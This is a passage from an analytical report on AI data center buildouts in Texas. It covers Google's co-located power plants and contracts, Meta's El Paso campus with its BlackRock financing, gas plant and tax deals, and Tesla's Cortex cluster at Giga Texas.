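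That separation will be hard to maintain if Google fills all six buildings, because Buildings 5 and 6 have no other announced source of power. Google would need to buy the gas power, get hundreds more megawatts from the grid, or leave the two buildings empty.

### Buying a power developer

Google has more control over power at its Haskell and Pampa sites because it bought Intersect, the company developing the plants. Intersect started in 2016, building solar farms and batteries. In December 2024 it partnered with Google and the investment firm TPG Rise Climate to put data centers beside new power plants. A year later, Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to buy Intersect for $4.75 billion in cash and take on its debt. Power Magazine's *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle* reports that the deal closed in March 2026. The deal included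 Intersect's staff and several gigawatts of projects in development or construction, but not Intersect's operating plants in Texas.

The model, which the industry calls co-location, is meant to keep data centers from waiting for power, since they can take less time to build than the power plants and transmission lines they need. If the same company builds a power plant next door, it can plan for both to start together, and fewer new lines have to carry power to the site. A co-located site can still connect to the grid, which lets it sell extra power on a sunny afternoon and buy power at night.

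The first project is in Haskell County, north of Abilene. Intersect's Quantum plant there has 640 MW of solar panels and batteries that can store 1.3 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Intersect said the plant would start operating in June 2026, when work on the data center beside it had only recently begun. Google has not announced how much power the data center will use. If it used 200 MW, it would drain the full batteries in six and a half hours, so it would need another source of power before the end of most nights. The batteries are most useful in the early evening, when solar output falls but Texans are still using a lot of electricity.

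### Meitner

Google and Intersect are building the Meitner Energy Center near Pampa, northeast of Amarillo. The data center is in Gray County, and the power plants will be there and in neighboring Roberts County. The companies plan more than a gigawatt of wind, solar and batteries, plus gas engines on the site. They promise that clean energy will supply most of the site's power from the first day.

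Global Energy Monitor's *Meitner Energy Center* page, citing state permit documents, lists 278.2 MW of gas engines for regular use and another 49.4 MW for backup, with a planned start in 2028. Levin reports that the four data center buildings will need up to 840 MW. Google has not given its own figure or an opening date.

A gigawatt of wind turbines performing as well as Goodnight's would average about 340 MW, and 278 MW of gas running constantly would bring the total to about 620 MW, well short of the data center's 840 MW. The shortfall would be larger because some of the announced gigawatt is batteries, which store power but don't generate it. Google may build much more than a gigawatt, use the grid for the difference, or run the data center below 840 MW for years. The promise of mostly clean power is easiest to keep in the last case, while the data center is small.

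Because Meitner's power plants are new, the site should avoid the Senate Bill 6 review that led to Goodnight's 30-minute rule. The law's general emergency rules for large loads still apply to any part of the site that uses the ERCOT grid.

Because the site is so remote, Google is also setting up an 800-acre residential complex in Wheeler County for as many as 3,500 construction workers, with its own utilities and transport to the site.

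### Power contracts and the energy fund

By November 2025, Google had contracted for more than 6,200 MW of new generation and capacity in Texas, according to Google (2025). It did this through power purchase agreements, in which a buyer promises to pay for a plant's output for many years. A developer can take that promise to a bank and borrow the money to build. The agreements therefore help the grid if they lead to plants that nobody would have built otherwise. Google has since signed contracts for about 1,900 MW more from Texas solar farms:

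| Seller | Contracted solar capacity | Month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TotalEnergies | 1,000 MW | February |
| Sunraycer | About 400 MW | March |
| Linea Energy | 500 MW | May |

A contract for 6,200 MW refers to the plants' maximum output, and their average output is lower. If all of it came from wind farms like Goodnight's, the average would be about 2,100 MW. Solar farms produce nothing at night, so other plants must supply the data centers then, even if Google buys as much electricity over a year as it uses. The contracted plants may also be far from the data centers. The solar farm in the Linea deal is in Matagorda County on the Gulf coast, hundreds of miles from the Panhandle, and the contract does not provide for transmission lines between them. Google has separately promised to pay for the infrastructure that its growth requires.

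The $30 million Energy Impact Fund is less than a tenth of 1% of the pledge. Google named the first recipients in May 2026, according to Power Magazine. They include groups that will improve energy efficiency in the rural counties around the new campuses, prepare homes near Houston for weatherproofing, and install solar panels, batteries and heat pumps for low-income households in Ellis County. These projects can cut people's bills and slightly reduce demand on the grid, but the fund does not pay for power plants or lines on the scale that a data center needs.

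A shortage of electricians may be a bigger obstacle to construction. Google is supporting a program to train existing electricians and more than 1,700 apprentices in Texas by 2030, which it expects to more than double the number of new electricians.

### Water and farmland

Google plans to cool the new campuses with air and use water only for needs such as kitchens, Community Impact (2025) reported. At Pampa, it has promised to limit water use to small domestic needs such as restrooms. Many data centers cool themselves by evaporating water, so air cooling could save a great deal of water in a dry region. It usually uses more electricity, though, because fans and chillers have to work harder. The promise covers only the data centers, and the question of water for Goodnight's gas plant was still unresolved in September.

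In 2026 Google also created a $10 million Texas Water Impact Fund for community projects, such as replacing leaking pipes. The company aims to replenish more fresh water than it consumes. The fund is about a quarter the size of Rowan's gift to Temple's water system. It could help several small towns, but repairing pipes in one town does not refill another town's wells.

Around Haskell, farmers worry about losing land as well as water. *Data center boom threatens Texas agriculture industry* (Lozano Carver, 2026) describes Cheyenne Buerger, a fourth-generation farmer whose family works about 6,000 acres near the county line. Buerger also rented fields near Haskell, but lost 600 acres when the owner sold to an outside buyer who wanted the site for one of Google's campuses. Buerger was first told to leave at once, then got 60 days to finish the crop already in the ground. From the family farm,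 Buerger can see the data center going up about four miles away.

More broadly, the farmers fear that data centers will outbid them for land, water and electricity. Google argues that air cooling means its data centers won't use local water, that it will pay its own power costs, and that its projects bring jobs and tax revenue. Power Magazine reports that the Quantum plant is projected to bring in $140 million in taxes and public fees over its life.

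If Google keeps its cooling promise, it will have largely addressed concerns about the water the data centers themselves use, but the loss of farmland is harder to address. The owner of the 600 acres chose to sell and presumably got a good price, and the county can expect more tax from a data center than from cotton. A tenant farmer gets no share of either unless the lease provides for it. Buerger's case doesn't show how much farmland the county will lose overall, but tenants elsewhere could lose their fields the same way.

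### Google's reasons for choosing Texas

Google has said little about why it chose Texas. Its announcement mentions that it has been in the state for more than 15 years and wants to keep the United States ahead in AI, a goal that a data center in any state could serve. Governor Abbott came closest to explaining the choice when he said that companies in Texas can "pair innovation with expanding energy" (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott, Google Announce $40 Billion Investment In Texas*, 2025).

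Google seems to have valued projects that other companies had already started. Crusoe had been building at Goodnight for about six months when Google announced its pledge, and Intersect had worked in Gray and Roberts counties since 2022. By taking over these projects, Google avoided years of finding land, negotiating with counties and planning power plants. Goodnight's owners accepted the 30-minute shutdown rule to get connected sooner, which also suggests that speed mattered.

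The Panhandle has strong wind, plenty of sun and large areas of open land, so a developer can build a power plant and a data center side by side. County tax relief probably helped too. Crusoe applied for it in Armstrong County in August 2024, before starting to assemble the land. Abbott's office called the $40 billion Google's largest investment in any state, but Industrial Info Resources, which counts active and planned projects instead of pledges, ranked Missouri first and Texas second in June 2026.

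## Why did Meta choose El Paso, and Tesla its own factory?

Meta is building one campus at the far western tip of Texas, while Google is spreading its new campuses across several rural counties. Meta bought about 1,000 acres of city-owned land in Northeast El Paso in 2023 and broke ground in October 2025. In August 2026, Lopez still described the data center as planned, but more than 2,300 construction workers were already on site by June. Meta expects the first computing capacity in 2028. Tesla put its computers at its existing car factory near Austin.

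### How $800 million became $14 billion

| Date | Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $800 million | The first of up to five phases |
| October 2025 | $1.5 billion | An initial phase |
| March 2026 | More than $10 billion | Meta's planned investment in the full 1 GW campus |
| July 2026 | About $14 billion | Buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment |

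The first figure is an estimate for the data center from the City of El Paso's *Meta Takes Major Steps Toward Building Hyperscale Data Center in El Paso* (2023). That data center was only a first phase, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta behind 1000 acre campus proposal in El Paso Texas*. Up to four more phases could follow, each with about 800,000 square feet of buildings.

Meta published *Breaking Ground on Our New AI-Optimized Data Center in El Paso* on the morning of October 15, 2025, and amended it five hours later to explain that the $1.5 billion investment, 1,800 construction jobs and 100 permanent jobs were for only an initial phase. The post also gave 1 GW as the size the site could reach. In March 2026, Meta committed to the full gigawatt and raised the investment figure to more than $10 billion. Much of the increase came from counting the rest of the campus.

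Some of the growth is real, since the cost of the first phase rose from $800 million to $1.5 billion in two years. Brad Davis, who handles Meta's relations with the places where it builds, attributed the increase to "having to grow with the needs of our business", according to Texas Standard's *Meta to build $1.5 billion data center in Northeast El Paso*.

The $14 billion probably leaves out the chips, since they aren't on the list of what it covers. It comes to $14 million per megawatt, more than twice what Riot expects to spend per megawatt at Corsicana, though the two budgets may not include the same equipment.

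### The venture with BlackRock

In July 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would share ownership of the campus with BlackRock, an investment firm. Funds run by BlackRock will own 80% of the venture and Meta 20%. Meta will manage construction and the finished property, and will be the only tenant.

Meta puts in the land and unfinished buildings, worth about $2.3 billion, and BlackRock puts in about $4.9 billion in cash. The venture then pays Meta about $1 billion. That leaves Meta with $1.3 billion of the $6.2 billion total, close to its 20% share. The partners fund the remaining construction in the same proportions, so Meta's share of the $14 billion will be about $2.8 billion and BlackRock's about $11.2 billion.

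Part of BlackRock's investment comes from $12.5 billion of new debt. Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised the banks, gives $12.6 billion and describes it as a private sale of securities. Either amount is larger than BlackRock's share of the development costs, so some of the debt presumably covers interest and fees until Meta starts paying rent.

Meta's release still calls El Paso an investment of over $10 billion "from Meta". Meta is putting only $2.8 billion into the venture, so that description is accurate only if Meta is also counting chips, future rent or BlackRock's money.

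Meta's leases run for four years and can be extended four times, for up to 20 years in total. Such a short lease would normally worry lenders when a building is designed for one tenant, so Meta also gives a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the property is worth less than an agreed amount. That amount starts at about $13 billion and falls over time. Meta used the same kind of lease and guarantee for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana in 2025, and presented the guarantee as balancing its freedom to leave.

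If Meta left after eight years, when the guaranteed amount had fallen to $9 billion, and the campus was worth $5 billion, Meta would owe up to $4 billion, provided the conditions for a payment were met. If the campus was worth $10 billion, Meta would owe nothing. Meta therefore carries most of the risk of an early exit, but more of that risk passes to BlackRock's funds and their lenders as the guaranteed amount falls. The guarantee covers only the first 16 years.

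At Hubbard, Google's guarantee protects lenders if Anthropic can't pay. In El Paso, Meta is both the tenant and the guarantor, so the lenders depend on its credit for both the rent and the guarantee. Meta gets a 1 GW campus for a fifth of the construction cost, and can leave after four years if its plans for AI change.

### A different grid

El Paso Electric serves the city from the western US grid. ERCOT therefore can't order Meta's campus to shut down in an emergency, and Senate Bill 6's connection rules don't apply to it.

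The protections for other customers are also different. In most of ERCOT's territory, companies build power plants at their own risk and compete to sell electricity. El Paso Electric is a regulated monopoly that supplies all the power itself and, with the PUC's approval, recovers the cost of its plants from its customers. If the utility builds a plant for Meta and Meta later leaves, households could end up paying for it.

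In *City Urges State to Extend Data Center Ratepayer Protections to El Paso* (2026), the City of El Paso asked the PUC to close this gap by extending Governor Abbott's June directive to utilities outside ERCOT through a separate set of rules, and by applying the same principles to El Paso Electric's pending cases.

### 813 gas generators

El Paso Electric plans to supply the campus with 586 MW, with 220 MW coming from its existing resources and 366 MW from McCloud, a new gas plant next door, according to Cleanview. The full campus will have 1 GW of computing capacity, so it will need at least 414 MW more, plus power for cooling.

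The McCloud gas plant will have 813 small generators instead of a few large turbines. Argus Media's *Meta funds El Paso nat gas plant as interim power fix* (2026) describes a five-year "bridge period" starting in 2027, during which the plant will serve only the data center and stay off the utility's transmission system. After that, El Paso Electric plans to connect it to the grid.

Meta asked for gas because it was the fastest option, according to a statement quoted in Inside Climate News' *Meta Wants Data Center in Sunny El Paso*. Solar panels and batteries could theoretically do the job, according to an El Paso Electric filing reported by The Texas Tribune, but they would need thousands of acres beside the site that aren't available. Larger gas turbines would take too long to get. The lack of nearby land matters only if the solar farm stays off the grid, but a more distant one would need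 transmission lines, which also take time.

In *City Opposes Proposed McCloud Generation CCN* (2026), the City of El Paso objected that El Paso Electric had sought no competing bids for the $551.8 million plant and had chosen it at Meta's direction, without studying the long-term effect on customers' bills. The utility's own resource plan included gas turbines that were cheaper, used less fuel and would last longer. The city also doubted that anyone would need McCloud after 2029 unless the data center kept growing.

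These are good arguments against McCloud as a plant for the whole city. They are less persuasive if Meta pays the full cost, since a company in a hurry can reasonably pay extra for speed. The central question in the dispute was therefore whether Meta would pay the full cost, including in the years after the plant joins the grid.

In a letter to the city council in June, Meta (2026) promised to pay the full cost of the plant while it serves only the data center, and "our full costs" after that. Meta also mentioned a financial backstop in case the utility is left with equipment it no longer needs. It expects its payments to cover about $40 million a year of costs that existing customers now bear.

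In September, state administrative judges recommended approving El Paso Electric's gas plant on the condition that Meta pay all the costs (Suarez, 2026, *El Paso Electric's application for natural gas plant clears first hurdle*). The city council wanted a firmer promise, and four days later it authorized a counteroffer that would hold ratepayers fully harmless (Ramirez, 2026, *City Council authorizes ongoing negotiations to protect ratepayers*).

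The PUC approved the plant on December 3 and required Meta to pay all of its costs (Walton, 2026, *Texas PUC approves El Paso Electric's $500M gas plant*). The regulators also called on state lawmakers to address the cost issue. The condition is easy to apply while Meta is the only customer, but once the McCloud plant supplies other customers too, someone will have to decide how much of the cost Meta should still pay.

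Meta has also promised to match the campus's yearly electricity use with 100% clean energy, a promise that still allows the data center to run on gas. In June, Meta was reviewing proposals with El Paso Electric for projects that would add clean power to the utility's system.

### Water

El Paso is in a desert, so residents have worried about water as much as power. Meta plans to use closed-loop cooling that needs no additional water for most of the year. The system will use more in the hottest weather, when the rest of El Paso is likely to need more too. Meta expects the data center to consume less water in a typical year than two golf courses in the Southwest.

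Meta's agreement with the city's water utility allows much more. The City of El Paso's *Data Centers* page gives the limits for each stage:

| Stage | Average gallons per day | Maximum gallons per day |
|---|---|---|
| Tier I | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Tier II | 750,000 | 1 million |
| Tier III | 1.5 million | 2.5 million |

The Tier III average equals the use of about 7,400 homes. Meta may never need that much, but the agreement reserves it.

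Meta has promised to restore twice as much water as the campus consumes. Its current projects should save about 177 million gallons a year, nearly all of it by helping farmers irrigate more efficiently. At the promised two-to-one rate, that would cover consumption of about 240,000 gallons a day. If the campus consumed the whole Tier III average, Meta would need roughly six times as much restoration. Two smaller projects will bring running water to communities that have lacked it, but they hardly affect the total.

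### The tax deals

The city and county agreed in December 2023 to forgo 80% of their property taxes on Meta's campus. The city's discount lasts 15 years for each phase, with an overall limit of 35 years. It covers the servers as well as the buildings, according to Celaya Solutions' *Chapter 312 Tax Abatement Agreement*, so Meta also saves when it replaces its chips.

The city values the tax breaks at about $110 million for the first phase and up to $550 million for all five. Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies, splits the first-phase figure into $73 million from the city and $36 million from the county. These estimates are probably too low now. Five phases at the original $800 million each would cost $4 billion, less than a third of the venture's budget, and the city contract has no dollar cap, according to Celaya Solutions.

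The city still expects to gain financially, because it owned the land before and collected no property tax on it. The City of El Paso (2026) projected more than $400 million in tax revenue for itself over 25 years and more than $1 billion for other local bodies. Whether that is a good deal depends on whether Meta would have come for a smaller discount, which the projections don't show.

To keep the tax breaks, Meta must invest at least $800 million and create 50 jobs. In its letter to the council, Meta describes its investment and job commitments as binding, but the $10 billion and the 300 permanent jobs go far beyond those minimums. Meta could stop at 50 jobs without breaching the city's terms, though it would be breaking a public promise.

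Some council members now want to undo the deal. Josh Acevedo has campaigned against the incentive, according to Construction Reporter's *Plan to Revoke El Paso Tax Incentive for Meta Data Center*. City officials warned in April that ending the agreements without cause could cost more than $1 billion. Mayor Renard Johnson said most of the current council had no part in approving the agreements, but that the city had to enforce them.

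### What El Paso offered Meta

Meta credits El Paso's workforce, business climate, local partners and access to energy. The record of the deal suggests that the land mattered too. The city had a large site ready for industry, in a zone where data centers need no special permission. KVIA's *City Council provides update on potential Meta data center* reports that Meta paid $8.5 million for 1,039 acres, or about $8,200 an acre. The total is less than a tenth of 1% of the campus's budget, so Meta probably valued getting so much usable land in one purchase more than the low price.

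El Paso also let Meta plan its power with a single utility. Electricity was still short, as the gas plant shows, but Meta could arrange a plant for its own use without waiting for ERCOT to study hundreds of other projects. Local tax breaks also attracted Meta, on top of the state's sales tax exemption.

### Tesla's Cortex

Tesla's training cluster, Cortex, is at Giga Texas, the company's factory and headquarters near Austin. Tesla uses the cluster to train the driving software for its cars and the software for Optimus, a humanoid robot. Much of the training material is video from the cars' cameras. The driving software runs on a computer inside each car, so Cortex doesn't have to be near the drivers.

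In 2024, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said Cortex would have about 100,000 Nvidia chips. He also said Tesla was preparing for about 130 MW of power and cooling that year, which would rise above 500 MW within about 18 months. The chip count is consistent with the 130 MW, since a standard Nvidia server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips would need about 128 MW before cooling.

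Tesla reported a smaller cluster, with about 50,000 H100s running in the fourth quarter of 2024. These would draw about 64 MW in the same kind of server. In its shareholder update for the second quarter of 2025, Tesla said it had added 16,000 of Nvidia's newer H200 chips, bringing Cortex to the equivalent of 67,000 H100s. On the same assumptions, the enlarged cluster would draw about 84 MW. A year earlier, Musk had forecast more than 500 MW.

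A second cluster, Cortex 2, was online by April 2026, a few months after Musk's 18-month timeline ended. A company can call a cluster "online" when only part of it is running, so the date alone doesn't show that Giga Texas has reached 500 MW. Counts in "H100 equivalents" don't show it either, because they measure computing speed, and newer chips do more computing per watt.

Tesla, unlike Meta, didn't start by searching for a site. It had opened Giga Texas in 2022 to build cars, and by the time it needed a large computing cluster, it already had land, a grid connection, security and many of its engineers there. It could build the cluster, Cortex, without buying or renting another site or negotiating with a new county. Cortex is therefore weak evidence that Texas is the best state for a data center, since Tesla might have built it at its main factory even if that factory had been in another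 state.

The drawback is that a factory site wasn't chosen for its spare power, and making cars also takes electricity. Giga Texas is on the ERCOT grid, so if Tesla needs a new connection of 75 MW or more, it will face the same queue and emergency rules as developers building on empty land.
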